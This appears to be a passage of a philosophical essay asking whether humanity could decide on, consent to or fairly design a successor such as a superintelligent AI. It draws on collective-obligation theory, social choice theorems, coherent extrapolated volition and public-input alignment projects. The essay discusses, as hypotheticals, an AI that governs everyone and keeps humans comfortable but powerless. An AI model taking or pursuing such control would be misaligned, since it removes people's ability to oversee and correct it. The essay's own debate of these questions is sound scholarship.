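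In one of Collins's examples, two journalists each know a different scandalous fact, and the government would fall if both facts came out. A group that also includes a third journalist, who knows neither fact, can still bring the government down, because the third only has to stay out of the way. Collins accepts that humanity has this ability too. By the same reasoning, if one company could build a successor to humanity, then humanity could, because everyone else would only have to avoid interfering. The claim that humanity can build its successor might therefore be true even if nearly everyone opposed the project.

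Collins argues that humanity cannot decide, and that only something that can decide can have an obligation. Even if every person alive separately decided to aim at halting climate change, she argues, humanity would not have decided anything, since each person would have had the final say only over her own decision. She also denies that a majority could count as the whole group unless the group had a rule to that effect, and a group with such a rule would already have some commitment to rational unity. Online debate and promises of the form "I will if you will" don't help, because they still leave only individuals deciding what each of them will do.

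If she is right, a worldwide poll that found unanimous support for a successor would only report billions of private opinions. A referendum with the same result could be a decision of humanity, provided people had accepted its rules beforehand.

For the second point, Collins argues that obligations guide action. We guide others by making demands or giving advice, which leaves the decision to them. We make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of infants or volcanoes. Someone with a good excuse for failing in a duty may still owe an apology or compensation. A creature that can't make decisions owes neither, which suggests that it never had the duty.

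The philosopher Bill Wringe defends the idea that some obligations fall on everyone together. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he accepts that a claim about duty must be addressed to someone whose behaviour it might change, but denies that the duty must be theirs. For example, if very young children ought not to make a lot of noise at a theatre, that claim is addressed to their parents, who have their own duty to make sure the children behave. Similarly, a claim about humanity's duty would be addressed to individuals, who would have duties suited to what individuals can do.

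His other example is Germany in 1945. One might think the German people had a duty to hold the Nazi leaders legally liable for their crimes. No individual German could do that alone, and after the defeat there was no collective agent to do it. Wringe suggests that individuals then had a duty to organise themselves so that a state with just courts could form and hold the leaders liable.

Wringe answers the argument about ability in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020) with the example of a boat sinking close to land. The crew could bring it in if only the non-swimmers were aboard, but they are too busy to give instructions, and the passengers have no time to set up a way of deciding. If the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, Wringe thinks the swimmers can't plead that they were unable to help because they were never a collective agent, since together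 they could have saved the boat by jumping out. He concludes that people can be able to do something together, in the sense that matters for duty, without forming an agent.

The boat case is persuasive but easy, because everybody aboard presumably wants the same thing and can see how to get it. Lawford-Smith discusses a similar case, Virginia Held's story of strangers in a subway car who watch a man being strangled. She says we can explain what went wrong by holding that each bystander should have been ready to act with the others, but that this kind of readiness works only where people share a goal and know their roles. Wringe says that his explanation of the boat is attractive but not compulsory, and that he is only answering one objection to global duties, not proving that they exist.

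Even some philosophers who believe in shared duties are cautious about very large groups. Schwenkenbecher writes in *Getting Our Act Together* that ordinary citizens' duties about problems like world poverty will often be collective "only in a very weak sense" (quoted in Collins).

Wringe gives a good argument that a group's duties don't depend on its members believing they can succeed. If they did, people could shrink their duties by demoralising one another. Someone who persuaded everybody that a solution to world hunger would never work would release them from any duty to try it. Similarly, a successor to humanity may be inevitable, but convincing people of this wouldn't be enough to free anyone from a duty to prevent it.

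He has since turned to regret in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents* (2025), and a companion paper, *What Can We Do?*, is due in *Philosophical Studies*. He argues that people can appropriately feel collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, so long as they could have formed an agent that would have prevented it. Lawford-Smith finds such cases uncomfortable. She can say that each person should have done more to organise, and she can lament the suffering, but she admits that her view doesn't allow her to call it avoidable. If a bad successor displaced humanity while people failed to organise against it, many would surely want to call the harm avoidable.

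### Who should build a worthy successor

"Humanity should build a worthy successor" looks like an instruction, which raises the question of who has to carry it out. Sometimes an instruction to a group is shorthand for an instruction to each member. Lawford-Smith imagines a supermarket that will stop giving out plastic bags only if no customer objects, so "customers should not complain" applies to every customer. Appeals for mosquito nets work a little differently, since every donation does some good, so everyone has a reason to give.

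Building a successor differs from both of these. A few thousand engineers might be enough, and there is no reason to think each extra person would improve the result, since they might be working on rival designs. Collins imagines God or aliens blasting the command to halt climate change from a giant loudspeaker, and says that any one listener would feel the command overestimated her powers. A listener who heard "build a worthy successor" would be worse off, since she also wouldn't know what counted as success.

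The instruction makes more sense if it is meant for the few who could follow it. It would then mean that AI companies should build a worthy successor and everyone else should let them, which is a much more contentious claim. The word "humanity" makes that claim easy to miss.

Some people may mean only that it would be good if a worthy successor existed. They can believe this without thinking that anyone alive today is entitled to build one, just as a person can think it would be good if a neighbour's house were blue without being entitled to paint it.

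Wringe's view allows for a duty that belongs to everyone together, but such a duty needs a basis. His argument for global duties, which he restates in *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism*, begins with a starving person in a failed state. He says she has a right to subsistence, but neither her government nor anyone nearby can help. If her right is not to lapse when she needs it most, somebody must have the corresponding duty, and Wringe assigns it to humanity as the bearer of last resort. Nobody seems to have a right that humanity build a successor, but people do have rights to life and security that a badly made successor could violate. The argument therefore supports a shared duty to prevent some successors much better than a duty to create one.

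### Whether people should create a body that could decide

Although Lawford-Smith and Wringe disagree about whether humanity has duties, they both think individuals can have a duty to organise. Lawford-Smith bases this duty on the good that an organised group could do. It consists of steps that one person can take, such as saying that she will cooperate if others do, responding when somebody else makes the first move, and persuading the reluctant. Some of these steps take no more effort than nodding or adding a name to an online list. An engineer could announce that she would stop work on a successor if her counterparts at rival companies stopped too, and she could do so whether or not they replied.

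Wringe derives the duty from the group's existing obligations. If a group has a stringent obligation that it is unlikely to meet without coordination, its members should, as far as they are able, promote forms of organisation that would let the group meet it. He counts an obligation as stringent if failing to meet it would lead to many serious violations of basic rights. Because of this restriction, the principle does not require a world state to deal with minor problems such as litter. The restriction also means the principle gives people much more reason to create a body that could stop a dangerous successor than a body that could commission an admirable successor.

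Lawford-Smith's version has a similar limit. If the duty depends on the good the group would do, it gives people who think a successor would be a catastrophe no reason to help set up a body for building one. They might still join a body that was free to decide against building one. Supporters and opponents of succession could both have reason to create such a body, since each side would otherwise have to live with whatever the other did first.

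People might not have to start from nothing. Wringe thinks members of a group usually have some duty to work through an existing institution if it could meet the group's obligations, because building a new one is slow and unpredictable. Existing institutions may be unjust, and the Security Council's vetoes are clearly open to that objection. Wringe tentatively suggests that people who support such institutions also take on a duty to make them fairer. Other considerations can outweigh both duties.

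A body strong enough to decide for humanity would itself be dangerous. Wringe sees no reason in principle why the world's population couldn't organise itself as one agent, but he leaves open whether that would be good. The strongest form of such a body would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power over the whole world that could prevent any challenge to its rule. People might reasonably want a much weaker body, with authority over successors and little else, but it would still need some way to stop a government or company that defied it.

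The attempt could also fail without anyone behaving badly. Lawford-Smith concedes that people who are all willing to cooperate may still be unable to agree on the group's aims or on who should lead it, and that organising is most likely to succeed where much structure already exists. People who disagree about what should come after them might find it easier to agree on a procedure, as rival parties accept an election without knowing who will win. But agreement might be harder if they could predict the procedure's result. On the panel of three, voting on the premises hands over control and voting on the conclusion does not, so anyone who knew the members' opinions beforehand would also know which procedure to demand.

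## Can the values of people who disagree be combined into one design?

Votes can be counted without the voters acting as a single agent, so a rule fixed in advance might still combine people's separate wishes into one design. Finding a rule that works is hard when people want very different things.

### A circle of majorities

Majority voting is the obvious rule to try. For example, if humanity consisted of three equal blocs, they could vote between an AI successor, enhanced humans and no successor.

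| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | AI successor | Enhanced humans | No successor |
| Enhancers | Enhanced humans | No successor | AI successor |
| Preservers | No successor | AI successor | Enhanced humans |

The Builders want the most capable mind possible and would rather have any successor than none. The Enhancers want people to improve themselves and would prefer no successor to a machine. The Preservers want humanity left alone, but if something must take over, they would prefer a machine to a caste of enhanced people who look down on everyone else.

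Each bloc ranks the options consistently, but the majority does not. Builders and Preservers prefer an AI successor to enhanced humans, Builders and Enhancers prefer enhanced humans to no successor, and Enhancers and Preservers prefer no successor to an AI. Whatever humanity picks, two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. Unlike the discursive dilemma, which came from questions that depended on one another, these cycles can arise when people only state their preferences.

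A chair could break the circle by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between the AI successor and enhanced humans, the AI wins and then loses to no successor. If the first vote is between enhanced humans and no successor, enhanced humans win and then lose to the AI. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so the chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

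Cycles may not be common. If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time, and real preferences are usually less random than that. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting avoids cycles when everyone's preferences fall along a single line. Suppose the line runs from no successor through enhanced humans to an AI, according to how far each departs from present-day people. The Builders and Enhancers fit this pattern, but the Preservers don't because they rank enhanced humans, the middle option, last. If they ranked the AI last instead, enhanced humans would beat both alternatives and the cycle would disappear.

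Actual designs are unlikely to differ in only one way. A successor could feel more or less, reason better or worse, and be more or less attached to human customs, and people could disagree about each of these separately. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when options vary in several ways, each one usually loses a majority vote to some other option. Someone who controls the order of the votes can then lead the group from almost any option to almost any other.

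### What Arrow proved

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether another rule for combining everybody's rankings of the options into one group ranking could do better. He proved that, with at least three options and a finite number of people, no such rule can meet all five conditions below.

| Condition | What it requires | A way out that gives it up |
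|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any mixture of individual rankings | Majority voting only where preferences fall along one line |
| Collective ordering | The group ranks every pair of options, without cycles | Majority voting on each pair, or change only by unanimous agreement |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Following a sacred text whatever people want |
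| Independence | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Giving points for each place in a ranking |
| No dictator | No one person's preferences always prevail | Letting one person choose |

The last row may look like a joke, but a founder who built a successor without asking anyone would be using that rule.

A more respectable method is to give each option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. Suppose three people rank the AI successor first, enhanced humans second and no successor last, while two others rank enhanced humans first, no successor second and the AI last. Enhanced humans win by seven points to the AI's six. If those two people swap their second and last choices, the AI wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about whether an AI is better than enhanced humans.

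This also means that people can gain by lying. Two people who put the AI second could pretend to put it last, and enhanced humans would win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that the problem is not limited to voting with points. Any rule that always picks one winner, and could pick any of three or more options, will sometimes reward a false ballot unless one person dictates the result.

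A cautious designer might act only when everyone agrees. This rule never produces a cycle, but it leaves most options unranked, which favours whatever already exists. The three blocs don't agree on how to rank any pair of options, so nobody would build anything and the Preservers would get their first choice.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule of this kind works for every possible mixture of opinions. One might still work for the opinions people actually hold, so a designer would want to find out what those are before concluding that their values can't be combined. A designer could also ask people for more than a ranking.

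### Adding up how much people care

Someone who slightly prefers enhanced humans to an AI and someone who thinks an AI would be the end of everything good may give the same ranking, and Arrow's rules treat them alike. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) took into account the strength of people's preferences, which he measured by the gambles they would accept.

In the table below, the Builders rate an AI successor 10, enhanced humans 6 and no successor 0. The 6 means they would be equally happy with enhanced humans for certain or with a gamble that has a 60 per cent chance of an AI successor and a 40 per cent chance of none. Economists call such numbers utilities.

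| | AI successor | Enhanced humans | No successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Enhancers | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Preservers | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total, all blocs equal | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| Total, Builders counted twice | 21 | 22 | 18 |
| Total, Builders counted three times | 31 | 28 | 18 |

Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. He proved that the group must then rank options by adding up its members' utilities, each multiplied by some weight. A ranking by totals cannot contain a cycle.

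The theorem does not supply the weights, and the result in the table depends on them. With equal weights, the winning option is to have no successor. Enhanced humans win if the Builders are counted twice, and the AI wins if they are counted three times. Equal weights are also less fair than they look, because every bloc's scale runs from 0 to 10, as though each had the same amount at stake. The Preservers might say that they stand to lose their whole species while the Builders would only miss an opportunity. A person's choices between gambles can't settle this, because they show how much she wants one thing compared with another, not how much she wants it compared with how much anyone else does.

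### When people also expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people agree about how likely each outcome is, but people who argue about successors usually disagree about that too.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the problem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split the cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

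If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. The robot could instead give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects 90 per cent of 30, which is 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this bet to the split. A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can't offer this bet. It splits the cake if the weights are roughly equal, and gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour if the weights are unequal enough.

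Averaging their beliefs doesn't help. A robot that assigned equal probability to the two colours would value the bet at 15 for each owner and would split the cake, although both owners had asked it not to. The problem is general. Philippe Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that if people differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, a group with one consistent set of each can respect all their unanimous preferences only by adopting the beliefs and values of a single member, whom Arrow would call a dictator.

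Critch and Russell avoid this by letting the weights change. They call a policy efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off, judged by each owner's own expectations. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) first showed that when owners disagree about the facts, an efficient machine must evaluate what is good for each owner using that owner's own beliefs, and must give more weight over time to whoever predicts its observations better.

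To update the weights, the machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it has just observed. Suppose two people start with weights of 0.5 each, and the machine observes something that one of them thought 80 per cent likely and the other 20 per cent likely. Multiplying gives 0.4 and 0.1, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2. After two more such observations, the better forecaster has over 98 per cent of the weight.

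A careful reasoner updates beliefs with the same arithmetic, but here it also changes whose wishes count. Someone who mixed several outlooks in this way would find that evidence about the world kept changing what they thought they ought to pursue. Critch suggests that this might even feel like discovering a moral truth.

### Whether people would accept the bargain

Alice and Bob have good reason to accept the bargain because both expect to gain. Critch and Russell also have a larger case in mind, in which two nations decide whether to share a very powerful AI. If the nations can't agree on what the AI should do, they may race to build rival systems and have less time to make either one safe. Critch's main motive for the research was to avoid such races, which most people would probably consider worse than a slightly odd bargain.

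But an efficient bargain may still be a bad one. Critch points out that a machine that serves one owner and ignores the other is also efficient, because nothing could help the neglected owner without making the favoured one worse off. The theorem therefore leaves the starting weights to negotiation, where each side will compare the offer with what it could get alone. People might also misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. And the theorem assumes that each side already knows what the other believes and still disagrees, which is unrealistic if one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't.

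In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell simulated how an agent serving two people with different beliefs can come to favour one at the other's expense. They put a software agent on a grid representing a frozen lake. An optimist believed that the agent's every move would succeed, while a pessimist believed that one in five would slip. Each wanted the agent to reach a different goal. It set off towards the pessimist's goal. When the ice was safe, eight successful moves in a row shifted enough weight to the optimist for the agent to turn towards the optimist's goal, and the pessimist's expected reward fell sharply.

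The optimist did even worse on slippery ice. The first move failed, which the optimist had thought impossible, so the optimist's weight dropped to zero and stayed there, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Desai and colleagues worry that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating.

Losing such a bet over a household robot would lead to an argument and perhaps the sale of the robot. People who lost a bet over humanity's successor might have no way to get out of it, and neither would their descendants, who never agreed to it. A religious community that was completely certain of one mistaken prediction could lose all its influence over the future as soon as that prediction failed. Being right about the colour of the cake also doesn't make Alice any hungrier than Bob, so it isn't obvious why good forecasters deserve more of what they want.

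The agreement behind the bargain may also deserve less weight than it seems to. Suppose the leaders of two rival faiths both want to switch on a superintelligence because each is confident that it will confirm their own religion and promote it everywhere. They agree, but at least one of them is wrong, and both might refuse if they knew the truth. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. If such agreement doesn't deserve much respect, neither does the efficiency that rests on it.

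The owners could protect the losers by guaranteeing everyone a minimum weight. But such a deal would generally no longer be efficient, meaning that when they signed it, both sides would expect to prefer some other deal. Giving up some efficiency for that protection seems sensible when nobody could undo the choice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The methods described so far take people's wishes as they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should first work out what people would wish for if they understood more.

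He begins with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is inside. You know that the diamond is in box B. If you want to help Fred you should give him box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known what you know. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone and to wishes of every kind. In outline, the machine would work like this:

1. It starts with all living people and builds a model of what each of them wants.
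2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.
3. It lets the imagined people develop further together, because people change their minds through contact with one another.
4. It looks for wishes that most of them come to share, that they hold strongly and that it can predict with confidence.
5. It acts on those wishes and otherwise leaves things alone.

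Yudkowsky wants blocking an action to be easier than starting one, so a fairly small group with strong objections could stop something a larger group wanted. He also treats the procedure as a starting point, so if people would, on reflection, prefer another arrangement, the machine should replace itself with that arrangement or shut down.

His two main reasons are that a few programmers shouldn't impose their morality on everyone else, and that people shouldn't have a reason to fight over whose values go into the machine. If everyone's wishes count no matter who builds it, there is less to gain from building it first.

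The proposal improves the wishes being combined, but Arrow's theorem still applies, because a group of better-informed people could rank the options in a circle. Yudkowsky would have the machine act only where people broadly agree, which means giving up a complete ranking. If the Builders, Enhancers and Preservers still disagreed after reflection, the machine would produce neither an AI successor nor enhanced humans, and the Preservers would win by default. Even they might not see this as a win, because a machine able to carry out humanity's wishes would already have a large part in shaping the future.

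### Objections and Yudkowsky's answers

Many people object that the machine would consult only living humans, even though animals, future generations and perhaps conscious AIs also have something at stake. Yudkowsky answers that if people would care about these others on reflection, the machine will take them into account. He also thinks that counting every living person is the simplest rule and the hardest to dispute, whereas a group that excluded some people would invite everyone else to do the same. This is a fair point about politics, but it still leaves the future of animals dependent on how much people would care about them.

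Others doubt that people would ever converge. A devout Catholic and a committed atheist might each become more sophisticated without moving any closer together. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know that they would agree. In his proposal, the machine would work out how far people would agree, and do little if they would agree on little. He hopes that people share more than their arguments suggest, since they have the same evolved psychology and many quarrels rest on factual mistakes. It seems plausible that people would agree that murder and pain are bad, but much less plausible that they would agree on whether humanity should be replaced.

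Another worry is that people might converge on something horrible. If most of them still wanted to persecute a minority after reflection, the machine might help. The rule that makes blocking easier gives the minority some protection. Yudkowsky also considered letting one person look at the predicted outcome and veto it, but not change anything else. That person would be judging by present-day standards, which the procedure was meant to improve on.

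Perhaps the hardest problem is that there are many ways to extrapolate a person. Someone who studied economics before philosophy might end up with different values than if she had studied them in the reverse order, and nobody can say which values she really wanted. Yudkowsky answers that the machine should extrapolate people as they would wish. But it would have to extrapolate them to find out how they would wish it done, so somebody must choose a starting method.

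In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates a further difficulty with a parable about humans who have devoted themselves to serving ants. Their council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that the ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. Conitzer doubts that the council's question means anything, because ants that could understand relativity would no longer be much like ants. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but this would reflect the council's idea of what is good for ants more than anything the ants wanted.

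The comparison exaggerates the problem if people could, with help, understand the options a superintelligence found. Conitzer considers this possibility but sees no reason to be confident in it. The problem is also milder for a designer choosing among three successors that people can already describe than for a machine choosing among futures nobody has imagined.

Yudkowsky did not present the idea as something engineers could build. In a later account he called it too complicated for anyone's first powerful AI and suggested that it might be a target for a second. The builders of the first would presumably have to choose its values in some other way.

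### Asking the public about AI systems

AI developers have begun asking people about their actual wishes, rather than the ideal wishes philosophers debate. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by roughly half.

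More recent projects have been broader. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then asked an AI model to rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

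On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This is encouraging, but the figure measures how well people's choices matched one model's interpretation of a document, and OpenAI says another model might interpret it differently. It doesn't measure how much people agree with one another, since two people can each agree with the model 80 per cent of the time and still differ on every contentious question.

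The company also kept control of the process. It chose the prompts and required participants to read English. Through internal review, it accepted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and set some aside for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not check the final wording with the people whose answers had led to it.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, looked more closely at the reasons behind the same group's rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from minus 10 to plus 10 and could add their own. After the team removed unclear or irrelevant material, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. They published the whole collection, including criteria that contradicted each other, and a shorter version with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt.

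Making the criteria compatible can remove the requests people disagreed about. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious or moral commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version leaves out both requests and requires a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. The team acknowledges that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the people surveyed.

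They then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Given two answers, a person preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking. The criteria therefore predicted the average much better than they predicted individuals' preferences. A successor designed to suit the average person might suit many people rather badly.

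CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* works on a larger scale, drawing on seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Agreement varied greatly with the subject. About 87 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73 per cent wanted to actively discourage such attachment. Only 54 per cent thought AI companions acceptable for lonely adults, and 17 per cent thought AI romantic partners acceptable. Many more people trusted chatbots (55 per cent) than trusted the companies that make them (about 34 per cent). If an AI company offered to combine everyone's values, people might therefore trust its machine but not the company.

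These figures summarise people's answers to questions about AI in their own lives, but don't combine them into a single rule. The OpenAI projects and Collective Constitutional AI went further towards a design, but for an assistant, whose makers can revise its rules in the next release if people dislike them. They can also let users adjust its behaviour, which OpenAI invests in because it doubts that one set of behaviours will ever suit everybody. The Builders and the Preservers could use the same chatbot with different settings, but they can't both get what they want on whether humanity has a successor.

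## Whose consent would be needed, and who could give it?

Even if a company found a fair way to combine everyone's values into one design, it would still have to explain what gave it permission to build a successor that nobody could opt out of.

Permission to do something that would otherwise wrong you usually comes from your consent. A surgeon who removes your appendix against your will has assaulted you, even if you recover as well as you would have from an operation you agreed to. Knowing what you want is not a substitute for your consent, so even a friend who knows your taste perfectly needs your permission to redecorate your flat while you are on holiday.

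A person's "yes" gives permission only if she is competent to decide, which rules out small children, and understands the main risks. Nobody can have threatened or manipulated her, and she must have been able to refuse without losing something she was entitled to keep. An employee whose boss tells her to take an experimental drug or lose her job hasn't freely agreed to take it.

The standard for consent is stricter when someone else benefits. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that doctors need much better evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from someone having a routine procedure for their own good. Agreeing to a successor could be more like giving the kidney, since the successor might get most of the benefit. Informed consent would also be harder than it is for a kidney donor, who can look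 at the records of earlier donors, because nobody has ever handed the world to a superintelligence.

### People now alive

The strictest rule would require every living person to agree, giving each a veto. This would protect anyone the plan threatened, but it would also let one person block the plan because she misunderstood it or was holding out for a large payment.

A veto rule also has to leave at least one option. Suppose the Builders, Enhancers and Preservers can each veto the option they like least. The Enhancers veto an AI successor, the Preservers veto enhanced humans and the Builders veto having no successor. All three options are now ruled out, but one of them will happen anyway, without the consent of the group that vetoed it.

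The usual solution is to treat one option as the default, which needs nobody's permission. If the default is to have no successor, the Builders' veto is useless. A Builder with a fatal illness that only a superintelligence might cure could reasonably ask why her neighbour's dislike of change counts for more than her life. In medicine, there is a good reason for doctors to leave a patient's body alone unless she says otherwise, because it belongs to her, but the future doesn't belong to the Preservers, or to anyone else, in the same way.

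There are still reasons to leave things as they are. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save her, so a plan that would kill the Preservers needs their permission in a way that a decision not to build doesn't need the Builder's. People who wait can also usually build later, while people who hand over power may be unable to take it back. But these reasons support a narrower veto than the original one. They give each person a strong claim against anyone killing her or altering her body or mind, but a much weaker claim to stop her neighbours altering theirs, even if the neighbours' grandchildren turn out to be something she wouldn't recognise as human.

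An AI that governed everyone would fall between these cases, because it might not touch anyone's body but no one could avoid it. Ordinary governments are like this too, and we let majorities choose them. We can defend this partly because the losers get another chance at the next election and partly because the winners have to respect the losers' rights. But a vote for a successor could easily be the last vote on the subject. Even if 99 per cent of people voted yes, about 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany, would have voted no.

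Whether the majority may vote away a minority's future depends on what the minority would lose. If the successor would kill or sterilise them, the size of the majority seems irrelevant. Ninety-nine people may not vote to take the hundredth person's organs, even if the organs would save several of them. The case is harder if the successor would leave the objectors alive and prosperous but without any say, since the majority would be giving up its own power along with theirs. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. If he was right, the majority might not be entitled to give up its own power permanently, let alone the minority's.

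But if the minority always wins, 83 million people decide for more than eight billion. A successor that let the objectors keep and govern a territory would take less from them, although they would depend on its goodwill to keep the territory.

John Locke held that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. By similar reasoning, anyone who uses a chatbot might tacitly consent to wherever AI leads. David Hume replied to Locke's argument that we might as well say a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule, because he could jump into the sea. Hume's objection is even stronger against tacit consent to a successor, because a king's subject could in principle emigrate, but a successor's reach might extend to every country.

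Others would rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under better conditions. Doctors do this when they operate on an unconscious patient. People accept this because she can't answer, she may die if the doctors wait, and most people in her position would want the operation. But adults who are awake can answer for themselves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, if asked, because he didn't know its worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. You can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have done so on Monday.

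Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition improves on Monday's deal because its machine would be guided by what people would want if they knew more. The machine might still predict that a woman who refuses a successor today would accept one if she were better informed. That gives her a reason to reconsider, provided somebody can explain what she is missing. If nobody can, she has only a prediction about what a better-informed version of herself would choose, and she has still refused.

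### People not yet born

Nobody can ask future people for their consent, and the philosopher Derek Parfit set out a stranger difficulty, now known as the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It starts from a fact about conception that McMahan explains in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*. If a couple had conceived at a different time, a different egg and sperm would have met, producing a different child.

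Large decisions affect whom people meet and when they conceive, so after a few generations they affect who exists. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Building a successor to humanity would surely change daily life at least as much as railways did.

A woman born in 2150, under an AI that keeps humans comfortable and powerless, might wish people had kept control. But if they had, her great-grandparents would probably never have met, and she would not have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the decision to build the AI hasn't made her worse off, so it is hard to say that it harmed her. For the same reason, it is unclear what withholding her consent would have protected.

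Parfit still thought that if the same number of people will live whatever we choose, the outcome is worse if those people are worse off than the people who could have lived instead would have been. That explains why the choice made before 2150 might have been bad, but it doesn't give the woman a complaint of her own. The principle also doesn't cover choices that change how many people will live, and a successor would almost certainly change the number of humans, possibly to zero. Parfit looked for a theory that covered such choices but never found one that satisfied him.

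Another philosopher, James Woodward, replied that we can violate people's rights without leaving them worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The airline saved his life but still wronged him. Perhaps the woman in 2150 has a right to a say in how she is governed, and her ancestors wronged her by making a world in which nobody could respect that right. The reply is convincing about the airline but a little less so about her, because the man already existed when the airline turned him away.

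None of this applies to people already alive. A child born this year may live to see 2100 whatever we decide about successors, and a bad decision could make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, long before she is old enough to agree to it.

### Who counts as affected

Perhaps everyone affected should have a say, whether or not they can strictly be harmed. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace this idea to a line in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere with an enormous gun to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Ordinary democratic theory would let only Americans decide whether to allow this, while the all-affected principle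 would give everyone in the world a say. A company building a successor to humanity would be in much the same position as the billionaire.

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it could extend voting rights beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

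Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, begins by asking who should make up an electorate. Voters can't settle this by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote on it. Goodin thinks membership should depend on whether a decision affects people's interests, not on whether it legally binds them. For example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it also affects foreign ones who fish the same sea.

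He then shows that giving a vote to everyone the decision actually affects makes no sense, because who it affects depends on what the voters decide. Choosing a successor is a particularly clear case. Choosing an AI would affect that AI, while choosing enhanced humans would affect children with altered genes who would otherwise never exist. We would need to know the result before we could list the voters.

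Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, compared with the way things are now. He accepts that this would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that can't be done, he suggests that international law could instead require compensation for people whose interests a decision damages.

Giving everyone a vote sounds absurd for most decisions, but it sounds about right for choosing a successor to humanity, at least among living people. The difficulty is that every mind any design might produce is possibly affected too. If engineers sketched a thousand designs, they would add a thousand populations to the electorate, nearly all of which would never exist. Somebody also has to decide which designs are on the agenda, and whoever adds a design would add the minds it might produce to the electorate.

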